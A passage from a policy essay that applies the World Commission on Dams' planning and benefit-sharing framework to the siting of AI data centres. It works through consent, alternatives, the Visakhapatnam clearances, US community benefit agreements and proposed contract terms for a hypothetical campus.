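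Other indigenous peoples have reached different conclusions. In Alberta, Canada, the Woodland Cree First Nation plans a 650-megawatt data centre that would run on power from an idle plant, and it holds a 51% stake. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have all passed moratoriums. A planner who assumed that all indigenous communities wanted the same thing would have been wrong about some of them.

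Elections are another way to test acceptance. In November 2026, voters in several American states could ban or restrict data centres through ballot measures, according to Meenakshi and Singaravel's *From US midterms to AP local body polls*. In the same week, two farmers in Bhogapuram, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, won local council seats by opposing a data centre planned by the company Reliance.

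The result of a vote is hard to dismiss, but every vote counts equally, however much the voter stands to lose. The 300 households near the example campus include perhaps 750 of the county's 10,000 people, so a referendum could pass with more than 90% in favour even if all of those neighbours voted against it. A vote therefore can't replace negotiation with them, although it is a good check on whether the negotiators speak for the wider public.

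### When talks fail

The forum agrees on a timetable and an independent dispute resolution body at the start, before anyone knows who will need it. That body can judge whether the parties are negotiating in good faith and suggest a settlement. If the talks break down, it tries mediation or arbitration, or the planners turn to a different option. If none of this works, the State makes the final decision, and anyone who objects can challenge it in court. The World Commission on Dams set a different last step for indigenous and tribal peoples. Where the law does not yet require their consent and the talks fail, the disagreement goes to a "designated judicial body", which each country would have to choose.

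The final step is the weakest part of the general procedure, because the State often promotes the project. A state that has already offered the example campus a $900 million tax exemption would be arbitrating between the developer and the campus's opponents. Judicial review helps only a little, because courts usually consider whether officials followed the law, not whether the outcome was fair. A commission set up by several states could instead appoint arbitrators, who would be less influenced by a single state's promises.

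The developer worries about delay because, at Cleanview's revenue estimate, each month costs the owner of the example campus $420–500 million. This gives the other members of the forum a lot of bargaining power and the owner a strong reason to avoid having a forum. A fixed limit, such as six months for talks and two for arbitration, would help both sides. Much of that time need not delay opening, because a developer often waits longer than eight months for a grid connection or a water supply and can negotiate in the meantime.

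### What "need" means for a private buyer

The Commission identified the five decisions that most affect how a project turns out. Planners confirm the need for water and energy, choose among ways of meeting it, prepare the chosen project, build it, and operate it. The first two come before anyone has settled on a dam. At each point, officials check a list of criteria before letting the project proceed.

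In the needs assessment, a government states which services people lack and tests this through hearings and surveys. A data centre fits this step badly because it uses water and electricity rather than supplying them. Its owner wants computing capacity, and private companies, such as carmakers, don't normally have to prove that the country needs their products.

If the owner used only its own resources, that would probably settle the matter. But the owner of the example campus would ask for a power station that other customers may end up paying for, up to 21 million litres of town water on the hottest day, the tax exemption, and perhaps a power line across land whose owners don't want to sell. A reviewer can ask about the need for each separately. Has the owner signed a contract for the power, or only sent the utility a forecast? Would the computers overheat without the water? What will the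 state's residents get for the $900 million?

Governments often answer that last question by claiming a national benefit. Officials in Andhra Pradesh say that Google's data centres in the port city of Visakhapatnam will strengthen India's digital economy. Bolisetty Satyanarayana, an environmental activist who has challenged the project in the state's High Court, argues that the data centres won't store or process Indian data, according to Pratap in *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment*. A needs assessment would have required the government to support its claim before offering the land, for example by committing to reserve some capacity for Indian users.

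### Which alternatives count

In the second decision, planners compare every reasonable way of meeting the need. The Commission wanted social and environmental effects to count as much as cost, and measures that reduce demand to count as much as new supply. Planners also have to explain why they rejected any option.

A developer has usually compared several sites already, in private, by power supply, price and tax. A county can't judge sites outside its borders, but a commission covering the whole grid could ask for the shortlist and add what the developer had no reason to consider, such as the town's spare water. For the example campus, the main options would be:

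| Option | Draw in the grid's busiest hours | Water on the hottest day | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed, with cooling towers | 500 MW | 21 million litres | Strains both grid and town supply |
| Dry coolers only | Up to 667 MW or more, on companies' figures | Almost none | 6–10% more electricity a year |
| Cooling towers, with power cut by half in the busiest 100 hours | 250 MW | Somewhat below 21 million litres | About $40 million a year in lost revenue |
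| Half the size | 250 MW | 10.5 million litres | $2.5–3 billion a year in lost revenue |
| Another site on the same grid | 500 MW | Same use, perhaps from a larger supply | New land, possible delay |
| No campus | None | None | No new jobs or tax revenue |

Flexible demand looks like the best bargain here. Cutting 250 megawatts for 100 hours saves 25,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.7% of the year's use. The owner loses about $40 million in revenue, but avoiding the capacity charge on those 250 megawatts would save about $30 million a year at the price in PJM's July auction.

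This assumes that 100 hours is enough, that the owner can pause or move the work, and that the grid operator trusts the owner to make the cuts. A long cold spell could require far more hours. But with a fairly small sacrifice by the owner, the utility might not have to build for the full 500 megawatts. A county that sees only the original proposal would not learn of this option.

### Why a feasibility study must not mean approval

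Studying one option in detail is part of comparing the options. The World Commission on Dams wrote that permission to study a dam should not signal that it will be built. The results go back to the planners, who compare them with the other options. Before a dam enters the preferred plan, the people it affects should have accepted it, and any indigenous peoples affected should have given their consent.

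Otherwise a study tends to turn into a decision. Engineers work out the details of one site while the alternatives remain rough sketches, so the alternatives look worse. Officials announce the project and attach their names to it. For a data centre, the early steps include an option on the land, a utility's study of the grid connection, and a letter from the town saying that it can supply the water. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they can leave a council feeling that it has already agreed. The town could prevent some of this by stating that its letter is only an estimate and expires after a year unless the forum has chosen the site.

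### Preparation, building and operation

The public learns about most data centres only at the third decision, project preparation. By then the developer has chosen the site, size and cooling system, often while local officials were bound by non-disclosure agreements. Residents can still bargain over a sound wall or working hours, but they can't easily ask for a smaller campus because the developer has designed everything around the original size.

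The Commission wanted signed agreements with affected people before the developer invited bids for construction. It also wanted planners to reconsider a dam if the bids came in well above the estimate, because the comparison with other options might no longer hold. Cost overruns on a data centre fall mostly on its owner, so the equivalent reason to reconsider would be a higher request for power or water. If the owner of the example campus raised its request from 500 to 600 megawatts, the forum would compare the options again.

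At the fourth decision, a regulator checks that the developer has kept its commitments before the dam starts operating. This check matters most before the reservoir is filled, because any family still in the valley will lose its home. A data centre starts up more gradually, which makes the check easier. The utility could connect the example campus 100 megawatts at a time, releasing each block only after the owner had finished the work tied to it, such as water tanks, noise barriers or monitoring wells. This condition would have given Memphis some protection when xAI paused its $80 million wastewater recycling plant after the computers were running.

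The fifth decision is made repeatedly. The Commission recommended licences of no more than 30 years, annual monitoring reports, and a full evaluation three to five years after opening and every five to ten years after that. Thirty years is too long for a campus whose owner replaces the computers about every five years. Each replacement can change the power use and the cooling, so it is the natural time for a review. Zoning permission generally doesn't expire, but a review could be a condition of renewing a water contract or an air permit, or of exempting the new computers from tax.

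### Visakhapatnam: a data centre cleared as a building

The Visakhapatnam project shows how residents can miss even the third decision. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub there in October 2025, with the Indian companies AdaniConneX and Airtel as partners. The state first allotted 480 acres (194 hectares) and later increased this to 601 acres across three sites. According to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*, two Adani subsidiaries applied for environmental clearance for the sites at Tarluvada and Rambilli on 9 April 2026. An expert committee considered both applications the next day, and the state authority cleared them on 18 April. Mongabay India (2026) reported that the foundation stone was laid at Tarluvada on 28 April.

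The state could move this fast because India has no separate category for data centres, so it treated them as buildings. Any building project with more than 20,000 square metres of floor space needs clearance, but one below 150,000 can avoid a full impact assessment and a public hearing. Each of the two sites has about 149,000 square metres. Together they would draw about 1,626 megawatts from the grid and have some 354 diesel generators for backup, according to Human Rights Forum's *Suspend Environmental Clearances to Hyperscale Data Parks*. At the same power use per square metre, the example campus would need about 92,000 square metres and would also avoid a hearing.

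Floor space is a poor guide to a data centre's power or water use, though it suits apartment blocks, where it roughly tracks the number of residents. The Human Rights Forum, an Indian civil rights group, wants a separate category for data centres with its own thresholds, for which megawatts and peak water use would be the obvious measures. The central government has indicated that it has no plans to create such a category, according to The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres*.

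The government can reply that the building rules still cover water. A minister told parliament in August that officials check freshwater supplies and recycling, the news agency IANS (2026) reported in *AI Data Centres Need Green Nod*. The stated demand is also modest, at about 0.5 million litres a day for the two sites. But data centres drawing that much power would use about 31 million litres a day if they had cooling towers and used the litre per kilowatt-hour assumed for the example campus. Either the two sites need hardly any fresh water for cooling or the stated figure omits most of what they would use. That uncertainty is a reason for a hearing, since residents had no formal occasion to ask which is true.

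The sequence also suggests that the state had made up its mind before the assessment. On 17 April, the day before the two clearances, it issued an order promising to "facilitate" any clearance that the three sites needed because of the nearby Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary. A hearing at that stage would have been less than the Commission asked for, because the land and partners had already been chosen, but it would have put the residents' objections on record.

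Objectors have gone to court instead. On 10 June the state cleared the third site, a 512-megawatt project at Adavivaram. Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councillor, has appealed to the National Green Tribunal, a specialist environmental court. He argues that the central government should have assessed the project because the site is 750 metres from the sanctuary and uphill of a drinking-water reservoir. In October the tribunal asked the central government to respond and set the next hearing for the 26th, according to Thyagarajan in *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance*. The Human Rights Forum adds that the environmental plan for this site leaves out the cooling system.

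Satyanarayana's case in the High Court is separate. In August the judges refused to halt the work but told officials to make sure it had the necessary approvals, Outlook Business reported. On 14 September they issued notice, a formal call for a reply (Verma 2026, *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam*). The state says it is taking care to protect the environment.

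He argues that the clearance covers constructing the building but not running a data centre in it. The Commission's separate checks before construction and before operation would have dealt with that distinction. He also argues that 160 acres belong to a Hindu temple and the state should return them. The state's lawyer said the temple would earn about 260 million rupees a year from the arrangement, according to The News Minute's *Andhra HC tells state govt to ensure all clearances*. That may be a fair price for the land, but the Commission also counted religious rights, which rent may not satisfy. The temple's trustees and worshippers would have had seats in a forum, whose members could have asked them directly whether it did.

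### Projects already under way

The Commission proposed an open review of every dam already in planning or construction when it reported, rather than exempting them or starting them all again. The changes would depend on how far the work had gone. At the feasibility stage, the forum can still ask for other options. During detailed design, it negotiates over layout, operation and compensation. Once construction has begun, reviewers check which promises the developer has kept and write the rest into contracts, and the developer pays for monitoring. A full review follows two or three years after the dam opens.

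This suits data centres well because their owners build in stages. Around Visakhapatnam, companies have proposed data centres totalling nearly 6,500 megawatts, 13 times the capacity of the example campus. In July 2026 local environmental groups said they supported investment but called for an independent review of the combined effects before the projects go ahead, according to Free Press Journal's *Vizag's 6,500MW AI Data Centre Push*. Such a review could still compare sites and sizes for the proposals without clearance, and check water use and backup generators at those under construction.

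Lighter treatment for projects under way gives developers a reason to start early. The owner of the example campus could quickly put up a 50-megawatt building and then argue that the other 450 megawatts were already in progress. To prevent this, the forum could treat any stage that lacks either a signed grid connection or a finished foundation as a new project, which would have to go back to the choice among alternatives.

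## Writing agreements that can be enforced

A settlement reached in the forum needs someone who can make the developer and the government keep it. In most of its case studies, the World Commission on Dams found promises that had not been fully kept. At Tarbela in Pakistan, nearly 2,000 families still lacked adequate resettlement twenty years after they had moved. American officials meant to compensate the Colville tribe for the salmon it would lose to the Grand Coulee dam, but had dropped the idea by the late 1930s. In 1994 a court awarded the tribe $54 million and a further $15 million a year. In India, a national assessment of dams approved in the 1980s and 1990s found that the authorities had not met the environmental conditions of approval in 90% of cases.

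Governments, lenders and contractors had usually settled among themselves the terms for resettling families displaced by dams, and nobody faced a penalty for breaking them. Contractors typically had to post a bond before starting work on a dam and pay a penalty if they finished late, but a ministry that failed to find land for displaced families usually paid nothing.

### The contracts the Commission wanted

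The Commission proposed treating resettlement and environmental work as strictly as engineering. The government and the developer would sign a *master contract* listing what each must do and the penalties for failing to do it. Each affected family and community would also sign a *performance contract* stating what it would receive and when, and where it could complain. A committee that included affected people would hear disputes, and families could then go to court.

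Agreements had to be signed before bidding because, once contractors are waiting, every week of delay costs money and families who have not signed are pressured to do so. The Commission also distrusted cash compensation because families had rarely been able to replace a lost farm with it. Families who wanted cash should receive the value of their property as of the day of payment, with interest if the payment was late.

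A *compliance plan* would list every promise in one public document, along with who checks it and how the developer pays for the checks. It was meant to prevent cases in which nobody knew which agency was responsible, or nobody had the money to act. An *independent review panel* would stop owners from being the only judges of their own work. At least one member should have the support of the affected people. The developer would get about a month to comment on each report before it became public.

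A *performance bond* is a financial guarantee, usually from a bank, that a developer provides so the government can finish the work if the developer runs out of money or interest. After a chemical waste company in the Australian state of Victoria went bankrupt and left the government facing the cleanup cost, the regulator demanded guarantees from 38 companies. By 2000 it had not drawn on any of them, and the industry's performance had improved. A bond makes little sense when the state itself builds the dam, so the Commission proposed *trust funds* for those cases, with trustees independent of the state.

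The last two instruments are the *integrity pact* and the *time-limited licence*. In an integrity pact, the government and the bidders for a contract promise not to take or pay bribes, and those who break the promise lose future contracts. Corruption also affected the Three Gorges dam, where Chinese officials embezzled about $60 million meant for displaced people. A pact matters less for a private campus, whose owner buys its own equipment, though a council granting land or a tax break could still use one. A time-limited licence lets a regulator change the conditions when it expires. Spain granted licences for 70 years and Norway for 60, so the Commission also saw a need for regular reviews while a licence runs.

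Nam Theun 2, a 1,070-megawatt dam in Laos that sells most of its power to Thailand, has tested the idea of a review panel. The World Bank backed the dam in 2005, and its reservoir displaced about 6,300 people. A panel of three outside experts, including Thayer Scudder, who had sat on the Commission, visited regularly and published its reports. The resettlement programme could not formally end until the panel was satisfied. In 2015 the panel advised against ending the programme, which ran for two more years.

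Campaigners still doubted the panel's independence, because the government had appointed its members, the project paid them, and their early reports had favoured the dam. The extension of the resettlement programme suggests that the members were willing to give unwelcome advice. Scudder said in 2014 that Nam Theun 2 had confirmed his suspicion that large dams are too complex and too damaging, but by then the dam had been running for four years. A panel that can prolong a resettlement programme has much less power than one that can stop the reservoir from filling.

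### Sharing the gains

Compensation at best leaves people as well off as they were before. The Commission wanted the people a dam harms to be "first among the beneficiaries", with a lasting share of its revenue, ownership, water or electricity. Brazil, Nepal and Canada have each tried a different way to do this.

Owners of Brazil's larger hydropower plants pay 7% of the value of their electricity, at a reference price set by the regulator. Municipalities that lost land to the reservoir or host the plant get 65% of the money, states 25% and the federal government 10%. The payments come to more than a billion reais a year (roughly $200 million). Nobody has to negotiate them, and they last as long as the turbines run. But the money goes to governments, and the law reserves none of it for displaced families, who may now live in a municipality that gets no payment.

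In Nepal, hydropower companies commonly offer local people up to 10% of their shares. Villagers bought shares in the 22-megawatt Chilime plant at 100 rupees each, and the price later rose many times over. The 456-megawatt Upper Tamakoshi project made a similar offer, but it opened in 2021, years late and well over budget, and then made losses. Shares give local people a stake in the company only if they have money to invest, and people already harmed by the project could lose that money too.

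British Columbia created the Columbia Basin Trust only in 1995, 34 years after Canada and the United States signed the treaty that led to the dams. The reservoirs had displaced more than 2,000 people in Canada, and local leaders had pressed for a share of the revenue. The province provided C$321 million, including C$276 million for investment in power projects. The Trust now owns shares in four hydropower stations and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on the region. All twelve directors live in the region, and local governments and the Ktunaxa Nation nominate half of them.

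The Trust is probably the best model for a data centre, because it has its own capital and could outlast the campus. But it did little for the people who lost their homes in the 1960s, many of whom had died by 1995. An agreement needs both a fund for the region and separate payments to the people who lose most.

### Lancaster's agreement

American towns have begun to sign community benefit agreements with data centre developers. *Before Breaking Ground*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, compares ten of these agreements, some of which go by other names. Three of them show how much the terms vary.

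| | Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Frederick County, Maryland | Festus, Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $20 million | Over $110 million | $45 million, if the developer gets a tax abatement |
| Water | 76,000 litres of town water a day per campus | 5.7 million litres of drinking water a day, falling to 1.1 million when a recycled supply is ready | Mostly left to a later plan |
| Noise | No louder than the quietest hour before construction | 55 decibels at the boundary | 60 decibels at the edge of residential property |
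| Power | All from "clean" sources, with certificates allowed | No terms | Developer pays for new supply equipment |
| After a breach | 30 to 60 days to fix it, then court | 60 days to fix it, then arbitration and court | 30 days to fix it, then mediation and court |
| After a sale | Buyer must take on the duties | County must approve, and the duties stay with the land | Some transfers need no consent |

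Lancaster's agreement is the best known, and the city's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) gives the full terms. The parties are the city and three companies that own the sites. CoreWeave, the cloud company that will be the first tenant, is not a party, and neither is any residents' group. Only the parties can enforce the agreement, so a neighbour kept awake by noise has to persuade the city to act.

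The city had little to bargain with. Its zoning officer had advised in February 2025 that existing rules allowed the data centres, and demolition had begun before the council voted in November. A campaigner told Keystone Newsroom (*Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers*, 2025) that officials had quietly classed the buildings as warehouses. In the agreement, the city also promised to exempt them from a zoning law it was drafting for data centres, if the developer submits plans for the western campus within two years. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* reports that the campaigner's group, Lancaster Stands Up, saw a version of the agreement only two days before the vote.

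Half of the $20 million goes to a community foundation and half to a city fund for sustainability. A letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay, secures the money unless the city accepts a guarantee from a large company instead. But every payment depends on the two buildings on the eastern campus. The western campus, which has about half of the planned floor space, adds nothing to either fund except possible penalties over clean power. Columbia Law School notes that Byron, a town of fewer than 3,000 people in New York State, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years from a 280-megawatt solar farm.

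The water limit is clear, but the owners' annual report to the council only has to cover clean energy, so the city must check the water meter itself. The limit also applies only to municipal water, not well water.

The noise clause sets its limit at the level engineers measure in the quietest hour by day and by night before construction. The Federation of American Scientists and Columbia Law School both criticise the clause because it gives no figure in decibels, but this is only partly fair, since on a quiet street the measured limit may well be lower than Frederick's 55 decibels. If the campus alone is as loud as the old background, the two together are 3 decibels louder, which most people would barely notice. The testing is a bigger weakness, because after the test on completion the city can ask for another only once every two years, and the owner does the testing.

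The power clause is the weakest. The owners can meet it by buying renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States, and a ten-year contract counts as compliance for the full 20 years. If an owner on the eastern campus contracts for only 80% clean power, it makes a single payment of $2.5 million. For a building that used as much electricity as the example campus, the missing 20% would be 7 terawatt-hours over ten years, so the penalty would be about 36 cents per megawatt-hour, compared with $50 for the electricity itself at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. An owner can treat a penalty this small as a fee for missing the target, and because the sum is flat, it gets smaller per megawatt-hour as the building gets bigger. The NAACP's model agreement avoids this problem by tying benefits to the megawatts or water that a project uses.

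For breaches that aren't about money, the city can ask a court to order the owner to comply, though a small city may not be able to afford to do this against a large company. Before a sale, the owner must get the buyer to take on the owner's duties under the agreement. Otherwise, the city may be left suing a company whose only large asset was the site it has just sold.

### Frederick County and Festus

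Frederick County's agreement offers better protection if the site is sold. The duties run with the land, so they bind every later owner. The county must approve any transfer in writing, and lenders' claims on the property must rank behind the county's. A bank that took over the site after a default would therefore find it hard to discard the terms.

The water terms in Frederick are also more detailed. The developer pays for a system supplying up to 20 million litres of treated wastewater a day for cooling, which spares the town's drinking water. But much of the wastewater would otherwise have returned to a river, so people downstream still lose whatever evaporates.

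In return, the county freezes its zoning rules for the development. If it later adopts a rule that reduces what the developer can build, the county is in breach and the developer's deadlines stop. A developer needs some certainty before spending billions, but the clause should allow new general rules on health, noise or drought. The county can also move the $110 million between projects such as school renovations and parks without the developer's consent. This flexibility is useful, but it means no particular group can count on the money.

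Festus is the only one of the three that offers something directly to the people living closest. Owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet (300 metres) can sell them under a buyout programme, from the first permit until three years after the site is approved for occupancy. The Commission would have recognised this as a kind of performance contract if the price is fair.

The other payments in Festus look less generous once the tax breaks are counted. The developer pays the city $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station. In exchange, it pays no tax on its equipment for the first five years and little for the next ten. At Virginia's local rates, five years of tax on the example campus's computers would be worth between $40 million and $1.1 billion. Festus would receive $15 million of the $40 million in its first five years. In a similar trade in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer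 will put $18 million into a community fund and receive property tax rebates that the city estimates at $529 million.

### Common faults

Most of the money in these agreements goes to public bodies rather than to the people the projects harm. A new fire engine is useful, but it doesn't help a family whose house has lost a tenth of its value. The Town of Lysander, New York's *Community Benefits Agreement Suggestions from the committee members* (2026) lists better ideas, including buyout offers for nearby homes and money set aside in advance for ruined wells and falling house prices.

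Paying individuals can go wrong too. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, a developer promised residents $10,000 cheques, and locals called it a bribe (Leong, 2026, *AI Data Center Developer Promises $10K Checks To Residents*). Paying everyone the same sum does look like buying their support. A payment based on a measured loss, owed to opponents and supporters alike, is much easier to defend.

Many promises include no way to measure compliance. Pima County's agreement treats the developer's contributions as projections, which the developer pays at its discretion. In St. Louis, the developer must make "reasonable efforts" to get half of its energy from renewable sources. Noise limits can also understate low-pitched sound, as in Frederick, where the decibel scale gives it less weight. Freedman (2026) reported in *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* that residents of Mount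 Pleasant, Wisconsin, are suing over a low, hard-to-measure hum from a Microsoft data centre.

Jobs are easier to count. The agreement in Warrenton, Missouri, requires the developer to create 70 jobs paying an average of at least $100,000 a year, and to make extra payments if it doesn't. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that none of the ten agreements has binding employment terms, but this seems too harsh a judgment of Warrenton's.

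Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. The Federation had to use public records requests to obtain most of the agreements. In DeKalb, Illinois, the company can review and redact documents before the city releases them. The Dalles, Oregon, arguably got a good deal, since officials said data centre revenue held a rise in water rates to 7% instead of 35%. But Hochard and Bogus (2026) report that the city redacted the water quantities as trade secrets, which fed suspicion of the whole arrangement. Brad Smith of Microsoft has said the future means "fewer nondisclosure agreements", according to the Daily Herald, and Associated Press' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026) describes similar promises across the industry. A town can test such a promise by asking for the whole contract to be public.

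Several of the ten agreements let the developer transfer its duties without the host's consent. In Marysville, Ohio, the original company can pass the agreement to certain buyers and be released by giving notice. The agreement does give the city useful protection if the data centre stops operating for more than a year. The city can then recover up to 100% of the taxes for that year and the two before it, secured by a claim on the property.

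### Heads of agreement for the example campus

The figures worked out for each cost can now go into the distribution table for the example campus, and each row leads to a clause in the agreement.

| Group | Gains | Loses or risks | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, investors and AI companies | $5–6 billion a year in revenue, plus the tax exemption | Their capital | Bound by the clauses below |
| Utility and owners of existing power stations | $72 million return on new plant in the first year; higher capacity prices | Little | Utility publishes what it built for the campus and who paid |
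| Households and businesses on the grid | $20 million a year towards old lines | $600 million of unpaid plant if the campus closes after ten years; higher capacity prices | Minimum bill, full exit fee, and new supply running before the computers start |
| Farms and towns sharing the water | Unknown | 21 million litres taken on the hottest day | Daily limit, storage tanks, and new capacity at the owner's expense |
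| 300 nearby households | Perhaps lower taxes | $6 million in house values; sleep and health | Value guarantee, buyout offer and noise limit |
| Renters nearby | Perhaps lower rent | Sleep and health | Noise limit and moving costs |
| Landowners on the power line route | Payment for land | Unknown | Price negotiated before any compulsory purchase |
| Indigenous peoples | Unknown | Unknown | Separate agreement, with consent |
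| Builders and permanent staff | 3,000 job-years of building; 150 permanent jobs | Injuries, number unknown | Yearly job and injury figures; payment for any shortfall |
| Host county | $40 million to $1.1 billion in tax over five years | Revenue that falls as computers age | Minimum yearly payment |
| Next county | Unknown | Shared water and grid | Share of the community trust |
| State taxpayers | Other taxes, amount unknown | Up to $900 million in sales tax | Smaller exemption if the owner breaks its promises |

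The main terms could then be:

1. The owner, its parent company, the utility, the water authority and both counties sign the master contract. Each of the 300 households has its own contract and can sue on it. An owner who loses pays the household's legal costs.
2. The campus may draw no more than 500 megawatts and take no more than 9.6 million litres of water on any day. Storage tanks cover hotter days. The noise limit comes from a year of readings before construction, with a separate limit for low-pitched sound. The utilities publish their meter readings every month.
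3. The owner provides bank guarantees of $900 million for the grid and $130 million for water, the upper estimate for 9.6 million litres a day of new capacity. Another $12 million covers house values, twice the expected loss. The guarantees shrink as the owner pays off the plant.
4. A panel of three checks compliance. The owner nominates one member, the groups that bear costs nominate another, and both sides agree on the third. The regulator pays them from a fee on the owner. They can stop the utility from connecting the next 100 megawatts.
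5. The owner pays 7% of its electricity costs, the Brazilian rate, into a trust whose directors live in the two counties. The trust invests part of the money in case the campus closes.
6. The duties run with the land. A seller remains liable until the buyer has provided the same guarantees.
7. The agreement lasts until the owner has cleared the site. The parties review it each time the owner replaces the computers, and the whole text is public.

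Most of these terms would cost the owner little. If a bank charged 1% a year, the guarantees would cost about $10 million, less than a day's revenue. At 9 cents a kilowatt-hour, the campus's electricity costs $315 million a year, so the trust would receive about $22 million, or 0.4% of revenue. The panel's power to impose stops would matter much more, because each month's delay to a 100-megawatt block costs the owner $80–100 million. A fine would have to be very large to have the same effect. The owner would reasonably want protection from an obstructive panel, so an arbitrator should have to uphold or cancel each stop within, say, 30 days.

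The data labellers need a separate contract with the AI company that rents the computers, because the owner of the campus doesn't hire them.

Some American states restrict community benefit agreements, and Columbia Law School warns that a city's demands could also lead to a claim that it has taken private property without compensation. The risk of such a claim is greatest when a council makes a permit depend on payments unrelated to the project's effects. Most of the clauses above are fairly safe because each addresses a specific loss in the table. The trust is more open to challenge because it shares gains rather than repairing a particular harm. The state could avoid much of that risk by making the trust a condition of the $900 million tax exemption, which it has no duty to grant.

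## Why governments rejected the dams report, and what they might say of an AI review

A state will attach conditions to a tax exemption only if it wants to, and most governments building large dams did not want the Commission's conditions. By 2010 none of them had accepted its 26 guidelines, according to Briscoe, who handled the World Bank's dealings with the Commission. Some had begun to resist two years before the report was published.

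### India and China pull back

The Commission planned its first public hearing for September 1998 in Bhopal, the capital of the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, and a field trip to the Narmada valley. Neighbouring Gujarat, which expected most of the benefits of the Sardar Sarovar dam, objected. Its chief minister took the protest to the prime minister, according to Rediff's *Gujarat government shuts door on team from World Commission on Dams* (1998). A state spokesman accused the Commission of "sinister motives" and said Patkar was "under the influence of forces working against the developing countries".

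Asmal made concessions in a letter of 4 September. He cancelled the visit to the dam unless Gujarat invited the Commission, and expressed "full sympathy" with the state's questions. He agreed that foreign campaigns had sometimes compromised a country's right to decide on its own development, and promised that the Commission would never judge individual projects.

Six days later Gujarat's minister for the Narmada, Jaynarayan Vyas, complained that the programme for Bhopal included a session on dams in the Narmada valley. He also pointed out that the Supreme Court was still hearing a case about Sardar Sarovar and that one of the commissioners was a party to it. Rediff's *Row intensifies over World Commission on Dams' visit* (1998) reported that the state government had warned the visitors that they could be arrested.

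India's national government withdrew its permission four days before the hearing, according to Dubash and colleagues. Down To Earth's *Not welcome* (1998) describes a politer refusal, in which India's Planning Commission asked for a postponement because of the court case. The World Commission on Dams held the hearing in Colombo, Sri Lanka, in December 1998.

Gujarat's complaint about the court case had some merit. Hearing witnesses is different from judging a project, but few people in Gujarat would have accepted that distinction when a commissioner was a party to the case. Asmal had called it a coincidence that neither Indian member was known for supporting dams. The coincidence hurt the commission, because few countries were building as many dams as India.

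China's withdrawal was quieter, and the sources disagree about its date. The Chinese government told the World Bank in January 2001 that it had left in 1998 because the Commission favoured rich countries and "anti-dam activists and extreme environmentalists". Dubash and colleagues found that China's member, Shen Guoyi, became less engaged only in the second half of 1999 and officially resigned in early 2000. Her ministry declined to send a replacement. The later date is probably right, since it comes from the staff who worked with her, but China may have privately stopped supporting the Commission well before she left.

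### The governments reply

India's first reaction to the report was mild. At the London launch on 16 November 2000, an Indian official told Suri, of the news agency IPS, that at least environmental groups no longer condemned dam builders automatically. Thirteen days later the junior water minister, Bijoya Chakravarty, summarised the findings in *World Commission on Dams* (2000), a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. She added that they were "not binding on the Governments".

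By February 2001 the tone had changed. India's water ministry wrote that the guidelines were "not acceptable to us" and complained that the Commission had ignored both its views and its data on successful projects. The letter Briscoe quotes gives these two reasons, although Down To Earth's *WCD report rejected* (2001) said that India had given none. The ministry told its officials to stay away from a New Delhi meeting about the report.

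That November, Chakravarty gave parliament a fuller answer in the Rajya Sabha's *Construction of Big Dams* (2001), calling the guidelines "Utopian" and saying India would not review its policy. India had 695 large dams under construction, 300 of them in the state of Maharashtra, though this count came from a 1994 register. It planned to add 200 billion cubic metres of storage in 25 years.

The World Bank sent Briscoe and a colleague to ask Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Jordan, Laos, Nepal and Thailand what they thought of the report. China suggested renaming it "Anti-dams and anti-development". Brazil warned that new dams would get no finance if the Bank treated the guidelines as requirements. Ethiopia said the guidelines would be unacceptable to countries that had not yet used their rivers.

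Nepal replied that its laws already contained most of the report's procedures and that the rest would cause confusion. At a workshop in Kathmandu, almost every speaker thought the report's priorities were too good to be practical in Nepal, according to Nepalnews' *WCD report 'too good' to Nepal* (2001).

These replies come mostly through Briscoe, whom campaigners accused of talking the governments into them. He finds it absurd that anyone could push China, India and Brazil around. He also has support from someone on the other side, Ramaswamy Iyer, who wrote the Commission's study of India. Iyer attended an Asian Development Bank meeting in Manila in February 2001 and reported that officials from Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Vietnam all called the report biased.

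World Bank president James Wolfensohn said at the launch the test would be whether borrowing countries and lenders accepted the recommendations. On 25 February 2001, the Bank told the Commission's forum that it would not adopt the guidelines. In March, 87 campaign groups from 30 countries protested, as Public Eye's *NGOs protest against World Bank position on World Dams report* describes.

The Bank gave its final position in its 2003 water strategy. It accepted the Commission's general values and priorities but refused to comply with the guidelines, for three reasons. It thought the consent rule amounted to a veto over the state. It did not want to stop lending to countries that had failed to negotiate with their neighbours over shared rivers. It also thought several rounds of negotiation "would virtually preclude the construction of any dam".

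Dubash and colleagues point out that the World Bank changed whose opinion counted. It invited campaigners, companies and academics to Gland to break the deadlock over dams, and paid much less attention to the governments that borrowed from it. Once the report was written, those governments' reaction became the "acid test". The Bank had little to gain by asking them so late, and a review of AI projects should find out at the start what would make governments reject its findings.

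### The case against the guidelines

The most important objection is about accountability. A campaign group answers to its supporters, while a water minister has to weigh the needs of displaced villagers and of cities and farmers short of water, and can lose office for getting it wrong. South Africa's water minister, Ronnie Kasrils, raised this with Asmal, his predecessor, at a meeting near Cape Town. He said they had fought for decades for a government elected by all South Africans, and that following the guidelines would surrender its power "to groups of NGOs".

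Rich countries had also built their dams before anyone asked them to negotiate. Briscoe gives the stored water per person as about 5,000 cubic metres in the United States and Australia, 150 in India and Pakistan, and 50 in Ethiopia and Kenya. The 200 billion cubic metres India planned to add, roughly 190 per person at the time, would have more than doubled its storage but left it with about a fifteenth of America's per person. Storage per person is a crude measure of need, because a large, thinly populated country gets a high figure from few dams, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

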